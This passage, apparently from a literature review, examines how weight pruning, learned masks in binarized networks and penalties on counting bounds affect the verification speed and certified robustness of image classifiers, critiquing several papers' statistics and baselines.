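Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40–50% for MNIST and 70–80% for the Mars images. The evidence for the MNIST range is weak, because deleting 40% of the weights raised the mean by 5.4 images, while the standard error of the difference, with ten seeds per group, is about 12.5. The gain on the Mars images is steadier at the smallest radius, but it disappears at the largest, 0.0009, where the unpruned networks and those with 70% of their weights deleted both average 39.1.

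The clearest result on MNIST is that deleting 80% of the weights reduced the number of proved images by almost 38, well over three standard errors. In Guidotti and colleagues' smaller network, by contrast, stronger weight pruning led to more solved queries. However, their study counts a counterexample as a solved query, while the MNIST comparison counts only proofs. Retraining to a fixed accuracy may also make the few remaining weights larger, which would widen the intervals again.

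Le and Cao focused on the variation between seeds in a later version of the work, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. On MNIST, the standard deviation between seeds was significantly larger than the biggest improvement in verified accuracy in the papers they surveyed, which was 9.85 points. None of those papers reported any measure of uncertainty. Picking the best seed does not always solve the problem. Networks that did well on one set of MNIST images also did well on a second set, with correlations above 96%, but on the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 31%.

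On the smaller network, neuron pruning's lead over weight pruning at the strongest setting (20 versus 14 solved queries out of 20) could come from a lucky seed, because the standard deviation of 29 percentage points is about as large as the gap. Luck is very unlikely to explain the lead on the larger network, where ERAN solved 39 of about 40 queries after neuron pruning and none after weight pruning.

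## Learned masks in binarized networks and the spread of zeros across layers

The pruning experiments so far describe a network by its total share of zeros. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained pairs of networks with nearly the same share and found that one could take thousands of times longer to verify than the other, because the zeros were in different layers. Both methods produce zeros during training, so the study does not compare a penalty with post-training pruning.

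### How a neuron becomes a counting rule

In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1, though sparse versions also allow 0. A hidden neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. These networks usually classify less accurately than real-valued ones, but a verifier can analyze them without rounding errors. Jia and Rinard used such errors to construct counterexamples for real-valued networks that an exact verifier had reported as robust.

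Suppose a neuron has five inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 + x5 ≥ 1.

Subtracting x3 is the same as adding (1 − x3) and then subtracting 1. Doing this for x3 and x4 gives

x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) + (1 − x4) + x5 ≥ 3.

The neuron is on when at least three of these five conditions hold: x1 on, x2 on, x3 off, x4 off, x5 on. Batch normalization changes the counting bound, which is three here, and can turn "at least" into "at most", but the rule still depends only on how many conditions hold.

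A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For a robustness query, the formula combines the counting rules of all the neurons with the allowed pixel changes and the requirement that a wrong class gets the highest score. A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the image is robust. The solver guesses a value and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records which guesses caused the contradiction.

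Zero weights let the solver infer more from each guess. If x1 and x2 are on, the neuron above is still undecided because it needs a third condition to hold. With zero weights on x4 and x5, the rule becomes x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≥ 2, and x1 and x2 are enough to determine the neuron's output.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translated each rule into ordinary logical clauses, using extra variables to keep a running count. A rule with n inputs and a bound of b needs on the order of n·b extra variables. Jia and Rinard instead modified the MiniSat solver to count directly, which cut the mean time on one small MNIST network from 2.249 seconds to 0.002. A reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper objected, in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), that other solvers could already handle counting rules directly. RoundingSat, one such solver, took 0.048 seconds on the same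 network.

Rounding the inputs also makes verification easier. For MNIST, Jia and Rinard rounded pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.61. A black pixel still rounds to 0 after an attacker brightens it by 0.3. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the attacker can change only a minority of the network's inputs, regardless of how many of its weights are zero.

### Thresholds and masks

A binarized weight jumps from −1 to +1, which leaves gradient descent without a usable slope. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The network stores a real number W for each binarized weight and uses only the sign of W to compute the output. Training computes gradients as if binarization left W unchanged, so W can move gradually until its sign flips.

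*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced zeros with ternary quantization, which sets a weight to 0 when |W| is below a threshold T and to the sign of W otherwise. They tested the threshold with and without an L1 penalty on a fully connected network with four hidden layers. The table gives the number of nonzero weights and the number of variables in the SAT formula.

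| Dataset | Training | Standard accuracy | Nonzero weights | SAT variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No zeros | 96.5% | 623,000 | – |
| MNIST | Threshold | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| MNIST | Threshold and L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No zeros | 82.1% | 623,000 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Threshold | 84.1% | 37,000 | 34,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Threshold and L1 | 83.7% | 35,000 | 34,000 |

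None of the queries about the networks without zeros could be solved, mostly because the formulas needed too much memory. The threshold alone was enough to make the networks verifiable. The penalty made the MNIST formula about eight times smaller but hardly changed the one for Fashion-MNIST. The threshold does the same thing as magnitude pruning, but at every training step, so the remaining weights can adapt.

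Narodytska and colleagues also adapted the ReLU-stability loss of Xiao and colleagues to binarized networks. The adapted loss made the solver three to six times faster. But when they added it to the MNIST network trained with the threshold and L1, the number of images with a counterexample rose from 13 to 43 out of 100 at one radius.

Jia and Rinard saw two problems with ternary quantization. The threshold and the strength of the penalty affect each other, so both need tuning, and convolutional layers end up with fewer zeros than fully connected ones. Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number M:

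- if M ≥ 0, the weight is the sign of W
- if M < 0, the weight is 0.

Every M starts out positive, so the network starts out dense. Weight decay, a squared penalty, pulls positive values of M towards zero, where a small update from the training data can switch the weight off. The straight-through estimator also gives M a slope of g·sign(W)/2, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight. Training on the data therefore lowers M when moving the weight towards zero would lower the loss. M has this slope even while the weight is off, so the weight can switch back on.

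With ternary quantization, W alone determines both a weight's sign and whether the weight is zero, so a weight can change sign only by passing through the range in which it is zero. BinMask determines the sign and the zeros separately.

### The same total in different layers

For the main test, Jia and Rinard used the same small convolutional architecture as Xiao and colleagues, with ordinary training. They ran their solver on 40 randomly chosen test images per network, with a limit of one hour per image. The perturbation radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

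| | MNIST, threshold | MNIST, masks | CIFAR-10, threshold | CIFAR-10, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sparsity | 81% | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| Sparsity of layer 1 | 16% | 91% | 16% | 84% |
| Sparsity of layer 2 | 40% | 90% | 48% | 85% |
| Sparsity of layer 3 | 84% | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Sparsity of layer 4 | 36% | 92% | 23% | 87% |
| Standard accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% | 54.78% | 55.22% |
| Mean solve time | 756 s | 0.002 s | 0.267 s | 0.003 s |
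| Median solve time | 4.281 s | 0.002 s | 0.006 s | 0.003 s |

On MNIST, the mean times differ by a factor of almost 400,000. Six of the 40 images reached the one-hour limit on the threshold network, and they account for 540 seconds of its 756-second mean. The medians differ by a factor of about 2,000, which is a better guide to a typical image.

The total sparsity doesn't show this difference because 94% of the weights are in the third layer, which is fully connected and about equally sparse in both networks. The first two layers are convolutional. They have few weights but use each one at many positions in the image, and each position has its own neuron and counting rule. The next table multiplies each layer's number of nonzero MNIST weights by the number of positions, ignoring the edges of the image, to give the total number of terms in the counting rules.

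| Layer | Weights | Uses of each weight | Terms, threshold | Terms, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 256 | 196 | 42,000 | 4,500 |
| Second convolutional | 8,192 | 49 | 241,000 | 40,000 |
| Fully connected | 156,800 | 1 | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1 | 640 | 80 |
| Total | 166,248 | – | 309,000 | 71,000 |

The masked network has only about a tenth fewer nonzero weights than the threshold network, but less than a quarter as many terms. First-layer neurons have on average 1.4 nonzero weights out of 16 in the masked network, compared with 13 in the threshold network, so many of the masked network's first-layer neurons can do little more than copy one pixel. The solver's search can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, so a fourfold reduction in terms can shorten the search by much more than a factor of four.

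On MNIST, the solver also proved 52% of the 40 images robust for the masked network and none for the threshold network. It was therefore often proving robustness in one case and looking for counterexamples in the other, which could explain some of the difference in time. The CIFAR-10 comparison is cleaner because the solver proved no images robust for either network. The gap there was far smaller, a factor of about 90 in the mean and 2 in the median, but the masked network was still faster although it had fewer zeros in total.

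A third comparison shows the threshold's disadvantages. Jia and Rinard trained the small MNIST network adversarially at a radius of 0.3 and used the threshold with two penalty strengths, one to match the masked network's accuracy and one to match its sparsity.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Total sparsity | Mean solve time | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, weaker penalty | 94.72% | 80% | 187 s | 30% |
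| Threshold, stronger penalty | 89.53% | 93% | 0.005 s | 35% |
| Masks | 94.31% | 94% | 0.001 s | 52% |

The masked network was both quick to verify and accurate. A stronger penalty made the threshold network almost as quick to verify, but lowered its accuracy by five points.

The same reasoning about shared weights applies to real-valued networks. In the MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues, 4,704 of the 4,804 ReLUs are in the convolutional layers, so zeros in a few thousand shared weights affect almost every neuron that the verifier may have to branch on. Pruning with a single cut-off for the whole network risks leaving those layers dense. Pruning a fixed fraction of each layer's weights would avoid this, so a penalty is not the only way to balance zeros across layers.

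### A penalty on the counting bounds

Balancing sparsity across layers was not enough to make a larger network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, fast to verify. With ordinary training on MNIST, the threshold version had sparsities of 9% to 28% in its convolutional layers, compared with 61% to 84% for the masked version. Both were 86% sparse in total, and both were slow to verify, with mean times of 2,522 and 2,595 seconds. Jia and Rinard attribute the slow verification to the counting bounds, which averaged 115 and 119.

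They write each rule in the form "at most b of n conditions hold", which is always possible by reversing the conditions. The five-input neuron above, for example, is on when at most two of the opposite conditions hold. A low b lets the solver settle a neuron early, because the neuron is off as soon as b + 1 conditions hold. It also makes the neuron more predictable. If a neuron has 20 inputs that behave like fair coins, it is on 59% of the time with b = 10, but only 0.02% of the time with b = 2. A neuron with a low bound therefore hardly ever switches, much like a stable ReLU.

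Jia and Rinard added this penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

eta·max(b − 5, 0).

It lowers bounds above 5 and does not change the others. The table shows its effect on the larger network with masks and adversarial training. The solve times come from 40 images.

| Dataset, epsilon | Eta | Mean bound | Mean solve time | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
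| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 89.23% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% | 87.60% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 87.82% | 69.04% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 87.82% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | 15.32% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% | 27.06% | 19.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% | 26.22% | 18.81% |
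| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points and reduced verification time to a few milliseconds per image for a network that had been nearly impossible to verify. On CIFAR-10, it lowered standard accuracy by almost 19 points. The weakest penalty would have been a better choice there, since it gave practically the same verification speed and verified accuracy with a standard accuracy of 40.80%.

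Easier verification explains only part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. The network trained without the penalty had higher standard accuracy but withstood attacks on only 15.32% of images. Jia and Rinard suggest that the penalty may have made adversarial training work better by limiting what the network could fit.

The penalty on bounds worked less well with the threshold than with masks. After ordinary training on MNIST, the average bounds were similar, at 4.3 with the threshold and 3.8 with masks, but the highest bound was 146.3 with the threshold and 22.3 with masks. The mean solve time was 886 seconds with the threshold and 0.664 seconds with masks. Like total sparsity, the average bound predicted solve time poorly, because a few neurons with high bounds can keep the search long.

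### Verified accuracy against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their final networks with the real-valued ones of Xiao and colleagues. Each cell lists the smaller network before the larger one.

| Dataset, epsilon | Verified accuracy, binarized | Verified accuracy, real-valued | Standard accuracy, binarized | Standard accuracy, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.29% / 91.68% | 94.33% / 95.6% | 97.44% / 97.46% | 98.68% / 98.95% |
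| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.42% / 77.59% | 80.68% / 59.6% | 94.31% / 96.36% | 97.33% / 97.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.13% / 30.49% | 45.93% / 41.4% | 46.58% / 47.35% | 61.12% / 61.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.93% / 22.55% | 20.27% / 19.8% | 37.75% / 35.00% | 40.45% / 42.81% |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks, including the time to build the formula. Jia and Rinard call the binarized networks' verified accuracy comparable in most cases, which is generous. If we take the better network of each kind, the binarized one was 3 to 4 points behind on MNIST and 15 points behind on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It was ahead only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by about 2 points. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out the lower accuracy and suggested using larger binarized networks, since verification was fast enough to allow it.

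The solver never timed out on the binarized networks, so their verified accuracy is their exact robust accuracy. A 100-step attack overestimated this accuracy for the smaller MNIST network at 0.3, which withstood the attack on 80.70% of images but was robust on only 66.42%. The solver was also fast enough to use during training. In the last ten epochs, Jia and Rinard trained the larger networks on counterexamples the solver found where the attack had failed, which raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 20.08% to 22.55%.

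### The missing comparison with pruning

Jia and Rinard did not test pruning after training. They mention that one could prune each layer at a fixed rate and retrain repeatedly, but say this would be especially computationally demanding with adversarial training. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the adversarial experiments, but it doesn't apply to the main test of layer balance, which used ordinary training of a small network. Pruning that network to the masked network's sparsity in each layer would have shown whether the masks did more than distribute the zeros well across layers.

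Every figure also comes from a single training run. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain differences in solve time this large, but it could explain differences of two or three points in verified accuracy.

### Masks on real-valued networks

Three years later, *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023) applied masks to networks with real-valued weights. Jia and Rinard kept the masks fixed for the first tenth of training and then penalized the number of weights left on. They trained two large convolutional networks, ResNet32 and VGG19, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four times per setting.

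The masks removed up to 97% of the weights with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. They did this with little or no explicit penalty, at a strength of either zero or 0.0000001. Training with masks took 3% longer than dense training for ResNet32 and 11% longer for VGG19. At high sparsity, BinMask was consistently more accurate than ProbMask, a method that draws its masks at random.

The 2023 study did not test verification, and the earlier speedups may not carry over. A surviving weight in a binarized network is always +1 or −1, but a real-valued weight can grow and widen the verifier's intervals. Another experiment in the study suggests that this matters. Small networks were trained with either masks or an L1 penalty to predict pancreatic cancer from health records, and the best versions predicted about equally well.

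| Method | Share of weights that are not near zero | Mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.8% | 0.005 |
| L1 penalty | 7.1% | 0.001 |

The masked network had about a quarter as many nonzero weights, but its mean absolute weight was several times larger. Nearly all the weights in these networks are in the first layer, where the width of a neuron's interval is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights. The masked network would therefore have wider intervals on average. Nobody measured how many neurons those intervals leave undecided, so we don't know whether the masked network would be harder to verify.

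### Later work on binarized and quantized networks

Later research has mostly improved the verifiers. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that is about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's and writes a proof that a separate program can check. With a limit of 500 seconds, their tools produced and checked proofs for 124 of the 125 queries that had no counterexample. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in their solver that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding.

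Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, verify networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1 without rounding the input. Their method is incomplete but accepts continuous pixel values, and it was on average 4.5 times faster for the kind of robustness discussed here. For networks with more than one bit per weight, *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses interval bounds to train and certify quantized networks.

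Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, use networks that are sparse by design. These networks replace multiplications with logic gates, so a SAT solver can work on them directly, and training does not have to remove any weights first. They checked the networks for fairness and for global robustness, which concerns all inputs instead of a region around one image, and report that the networks kept strong predictive performance on five datasets.

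## Repeated pruning combined with adversarial or certified training

Most of the studies so far pruned each network only once. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, pruned the same network 16 times, retrained it after each round, and ran a complete verifier on every resulting network. Verified accuracy rose both with adversarial training and with certified training, but standard accuracy fell with adversarial training and rose with certified training.

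### Sixteen rounds on a seven-layer network

The network has five convolutional layers, each with batch normalization, and two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10 it has about 76,000 ReLUs, twelve times as many as the network of Xiao and colleagues. It was the largest network that Li and colleagues could verify completely on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They ran Beta-CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, on 200 test images per dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

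Each round deleted 20% of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained them for 200 epochs. After 16 rounds, 2.8% of the convolutional weights were left. The fully connected layers kept all their weights, about 206,000 of the network's 670,000, so even the sparsest network had a third of the original weights.

For adversarial training, Li and colleagues used a one-step attack and an extra loss term that keeps this weak attack useful. For certified training, they used CROWN-IBP, which computes a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's score minus each wrong class's score. The usual classification loss then uses these bounds in place of the actual score differences. By the time training reaches the full perturbation radius, all the bounds come from interval arithmetic.

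### How each method chooses what to delete

Besides magnitude pruning, Li and colleagues tested SNIP and Taylor pruning. Both estimate how much removing a weight would change the loss by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. As a check, they also deleted weights at random, but the resulting networks were too inaccurate to be of interest.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argue that small weights can still matter for robustness, so the robust loss itself should decide which ones to delete. They start from a trained network with weights theta and look for a mask m of zeros and ones that minimises

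the average of L(theta·m, x, y), with at most k ones in m.

Here L is the loss on attacked images or a certified loss, and the weights stay fixed. Gradient descent can't search over zeros and ones, so each weight gets a score. The network uses only the k weights with the largest scores in absolute value, but training updates every score, so a deleted weight can return. The scores start out proportional to the weights, so the search begins close to magnitude pruning. After 20 epochs Sehwag and colleagues fixed the mask and fine-tuned the surviving weights for 100 more.

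This test used CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, then verified accuracy, for the larger of the two networks.

| Weights deleted | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% / 45.5% | 58.0% / 45.5% |
| 90% | 58.9% / 46.9% | 59.1% / 47.0% |
| 95% | 57.2% / 46.1% | 57.8% / 46.2% |
| 99% | 42.9% / 34.6% | 47.7% / 39.4% |

Deleting 90% of the weights improved the network slightly, and learning the mask made almost no difference until 99% were deleted. With MixTrain, another kind of certified training, learning the mask already mattered at 90%. At that sparsity, the smaller network had a verified accuracy of 41.0% with HYDRA and 35.3% with magnitude pruning, both well below the dense network's 46.8%.

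Li and colleagues reran the published HYDRA code on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and found that magnitude pruning did better than HYDRA at every sparsity. With 99% of the weights deleted, magnitude pruning reached a verified accuracy of 47.5% in their run, while Sehwag and colleagues had reported 38.2% for the same method. This difference between the two runs is larger than the difference between HYDRA and magnitude pruning in either run.

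One HYDRA experiment suggests that deleting weights can by itself make a network certifiable, at least under a weaker guarantee. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes the most common prediction, and certifies robustness with high probability rather than certainty. Sehwag and colleagues used a mask learned for this purpose to delete half the weights of an adversarially trained network, and left the rest unchanged. Smoothing then certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 61.1% for a dense network trained for smoothing.

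Two of the methods that Li and colleagues compared, network slimming and StructLTH, delete whole channels. Network slimming relies on an L1 penalty, which StructLTH does not use. StructLTH first runs magnitude pruning, then ranks the channels by the total magnitude of their remaining weights. It deletes the lowest-ranked channels and restores the pruned weights in the channels it keeps.

### The normalized stability loss

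Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of unstable neurons directly. The stability loss of Xiao and colleagues, −tanh(1 + l·u), works badly with batch normalization because shrinking the scale gamma lowers the loss without making the neuron stable. For example, if a neuron has zero shift and its interval [l, u] is [−1, 1] when gamma is 1, its loss is −tanh(0) = 0. Reducing gamma to 0.1 shrinks the interval to [−0.1, 0.1] and lowers the loss to −tanh(0.99) = −0.76, although zero is still in the middle of the interval.

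Their normalized version is

−tanh(1 + l·u/gamma^2).

In the example, l·u/gamma^2 is −1 for both values of gamma, so the loss stays at 0. Training can lower the loss only by moving the interval away from zero relative to its width, or by narrowing it before gamma is applied. Li and colleagues also stop the loss's gradient from reaching gamma, so that the loss does not interfere with normalization. They add the loss to training with a weight of 0.01 and combine it with magnitude pruning or HYDRA.

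They measured instability as the average of −l·u over all neurons. The original loss produced lower instability than the normalized one but also lower verified accuracy under certified training. This may be because, as in the example, small scales reduce −l·u even if no neuron becomes stable.

### The results on CIFAR-10

For each method, Li and colleagues verified the network from every round and reported the one with the highest verified accuracy. The table gives the results at an epsilon of 2/255, with adversarial training in the first three columns of figures and certified training in the last two.

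| Method | Standard (adv.) | Under attack (adv.) | Verified (adv.) | Standard (cert.) | Verified (cert.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Magnitude pruning | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| SNIP | 61.5% | 55.1% | 22.5% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| Taylor pruning | 59.7% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 59.9% | 47.6% |
| HYDRA | 60.4% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 60.5% | 48.3% |
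| HYDRA, normalized loss | 54.9% | 48.4% | 25.0% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| Magnitude, original loss | 60.2% | 54.2% | 23.5% | 58.6% | 46.3% |
| Magnitude, normalized loss | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| StructLTH | 55.6% | 48.3% | 14.0% | 57.5% | 44.6% |
| Network slimming | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 59.2% | 47.5% |

Some of the printed gains do not match these accuracies. Under adversarial training, the paper reports gains of 23.0 points for magnitude pruning with the normalized loss and 22.0 for HYDRA with the same loss, but both gains are 23.5. At 8/255, where only certified training was tested, the text reports that the normalized loss raised verified accuracy by 2.9 points and standard accuracy by 2.3, but the accuracies in the paper's table give gains of 2.2 and 2.9.

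Under certified training, magnitude pruning gained 7.1 points alone and 8.2 with the normalized loss. The 1.1-point difference is small, but the normalized loss also helped magnitude pruning on both other datasets, at the larger radius and with a second form of certified training. Part of this benefit could come from weight decay, which Li and colleagues turned off for the runs with a stability loss and left on for the others. They don't report results for a dense network trained with the normalized loss, so its effect without pruning is unknown.

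### Why accuracy falls in one case and rises in the other

The adversarially trained dense network withstood attacks on 68.6% of images, but the verifier proved it robust on only 3 of 200. After magnitude pruning, the verifier proved robustness on 47, although accuracy under attack fell by 13 points. The pruned network was therefore probably less robust than the dense one, and verified accuracy rose because the verifier could prove robustness on a much larger share of the images where the network was still robust.

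Li and colleagues attribute the fall in standard accuracy to a drop in the share of unstable neurons as sparsity rose. They argue that a network whose neurons are all stable is a linear function, which can't fit complicated data. But stability makes the network linear only within the region around one image. The same neuron can be on around one image and off around another, so a network can be linear around each image and still be a complicated function overall.

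A simpler explanation is that the sparsest networks had too few convolutional weights left. Under adversarial training, every method that deletes single weights reached its best verified accuracy in the last round, when 2.8% of the convolutional weights remained. At this sparsity, magnitude pruning lowered standard accuracy by 20.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN, which are easier to classify. Verified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 39.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.0% to 31.0% on SVHN.

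Certified training, by contrast, produces a dense network that is easy to verify but inaccurate. The pruned networks with the best results kept far more of their weights, 13% with magnitude pruning and 21% with the normalized loss added. The verifier averaged 6.7 seconds per image on the dense network and about the same on the pruned one. With a limit of 300 seconds, at most 2.2% of the images could have timed out, so fewer timeouts cannot explain a gain of 7.1 points.

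The gap between standard and verified accuracy also hardly changed, from 11.1 points for the dense network to 10.9 after magnitude pruning. The pruned network classified more images correctly, and about the same proportion of those were provably robust. Under certified training, pruning improved the network itself rather than the verifier's ability to handle it.

This may happen because every weight widens the interval bounds, whether or not the network needs it. Suppose a neuron has 10 useful weights of 0.05 and 90 weights of 0.01 that contribute little to the result. The sum of absolute weights, which sets the width of the neuron's interval, is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Pruning the 90 small weights reduces the sum to 0.5, so the useful weights could grow to 2.8 times their size before the interval was as wide as before. A certified loss that had kept the useful weights small would then let them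 grow, and the effect compounds over several layers. Li and colleagues did not measure the surviving weights, so this remains a hypothesis.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the same two starting points. Adversarial training optimises the loss at particular attacked images, which does nothing to keep the verifier's bounds narrow. Training on the bounds keeps them narrow but greatly reduces standard accuracy. Pruning seems to compensate for whichever weakness the training method has.

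### Removing channels with and without a penalty

Guidotti and colleagues did not test networks that were trained without a sparsity penalty and then had neurons pruned. Comparing StructLTH with network slimming comes close to filling that gap, since both delete channels but only slimming uses a penalty. Under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the best network from each method had 35% of its channels left. The slimming network had a verified accuracy of 26.0%, compared with 14.0% for StructLTH, and its standard accuracy was 1.3 points higher. The verifier also took about half as long on the slimming network, 73 seconds per image compared with 144.

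This favours the penalty, and slimming was also ahead on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Under certified training, slimming led only on CIFAR-10, by 2.9 points, and trailed by 0.6 points on each of the other two datasets. A certified loss already discourages large weights, so adding a penalty may have less effect. The two methods also rank channels differently, which could explain part of the difference in either direction.

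Removing channels also speeds up verification and reduces memory use. Every three rounds of channel pruning removed about 30% of the channels and cut an incomplete verifier's running time by about half for networks from certified training and by 60–80% for those from adversarial training. Li and colleagues therefore recommend slimming when computation is limited, and magnitude pruning, with or without the normalized loss, when verified accuracy matters most.

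### Rewinding against fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also compared rewinding the weights with fine-tuning them after each pruning round. Under certified training, fine-tuning always gave lower verified accuracy than rewinding, and the network's accuracy tended to collapse at the third round.

The comparison varied the learning rate as well as the weights. Rewound networks restarted with the full learning rate, while fine-tuned ones continued at the previous round's final rate, which was a hundred times smaller. A network that has just lost a fifth of its convolutional weights may be unable to recover in steps that small. Renda and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, keeping the trained weights but restarting the learning-rate schedule also beat standard fine-tuning, so the learning rate may explain most of the result. HYDRA's fine-tuned networks did not collapse, although Sehwag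 and colleagues pruned them only once and much more severely.

Rewinding may help certified training in particular because, by the end of a round, the loss has kept the weights small for many epochs in a denser network. Starting again from the initial values lets the sparser network learn larger weights. Testing this would require a third version that keeps the trained weights but restarts the learning rate.

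### How far the gains can be trusted

Each adversarial result comes from a single seed, which is a concern because Le and Cao found that verified accuracy varies a lot between seeds. Pruning clearly helped, since all nine methods raised verified accuracy by at least 12.5 points on all three datasets. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because on CIFAR-10 every method except StructLTH ended up between 22.5% and 26.0%, a difference of seven images.

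The certified results are averages over five seeds, but Li and colleagues chose the best round using the same 200 images on which they reported the result, so each pruned network had many chances to do well and the dense network had only one. When they chose the best round separately for each seed, which adds more opportunities for luck, the result rose from 50.1% to 50.3% for magnitude pruning and from 46.3% to 48.6% for the original stability loss. Picking the best round probably did not add several points, at least for magnitude pruning.

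Unequal training is a more serious problem. A network with 13% of its convolutional weights left has been through nine rounds of pruning and ten training runs, or 2,000 epochs, while the dense network had 200. The surviving weights were trained for only 200 epochs, since each round restarted from the initial values, but the choice of which weights to keep drew on all the earlier runs. A fair baseline would use the same amount of computation on the dense network, for example by trying ten settings and keeping the best.

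Such tuning can produce gains as large as those from pruning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) searched over the settings of several certified training methods, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search found a dense network with 76.33% standard accuracy and 60.94% verified accuracy, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in an earlier benchmark.

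They also tested the effect of tuning on the test images, which is common in this field. At this radius, settings chosen on held-out training images always gave worse trade-offs than settings chosen on the test images. Some of that loss may come from setting aside a fifth of the training data, but results tuned on test images, including those of Li and colleagues, may still be too optimistic.

Li and colleagues extend an idea of Frankle and Carbin to define certified lottery tickets as sparse networks that match the dense network in both standard and verified accuracy. The weak baseline also matters here, because a ticket that matches a poorly tuned dense network may not match a well-tuned one. At 2/255, every pruning method in the table produced a ticket under certified training. At 8/255, the dense network had 36.1% standard and 29.3% verified accuracy, and only magnitude pruning with the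 normalized loss exceeded both, with 39.0% and 31.5%. Plain magnitude pruning had 35.0% and 29.8%.

### Certified training without pruning in 2025 and 2026

Recent certified training has overtaken these results without deleting any weights. It mixes the two losses that Li and colleagues used separately. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

(1 − alpha)·(loss on an attacked image) + alpha·(loss from interval bounds).

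SABR instead computes interval bounds over a small box around an attacked image, so the bounds are narrower than over the whole region. Both methods reduce how strongly interval bounds constrain the weights, and pruning may have done the same in the earlier study.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaced the first term with one that uses a teacher network. In their method, AD-CERT, the adversarially trained teacher classifies the clean image, and a second network is trained to give similar probabilities for the attacked image. The teacher had a standard accuracy of 88.67%, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained with it had a verified accuracy of 65.08%. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses an adversarially trained teacher but matches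 the values in the last hidden layer.

The next table compares the best results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with those of Li and colleagues, including their highest verified accuracy, which they got with FastIBP, a slower form of certified training.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, dense | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Li and colleagues, pruned | 62.2% | 51.2% |
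| Li and colleagues, pruned, FastIBP | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
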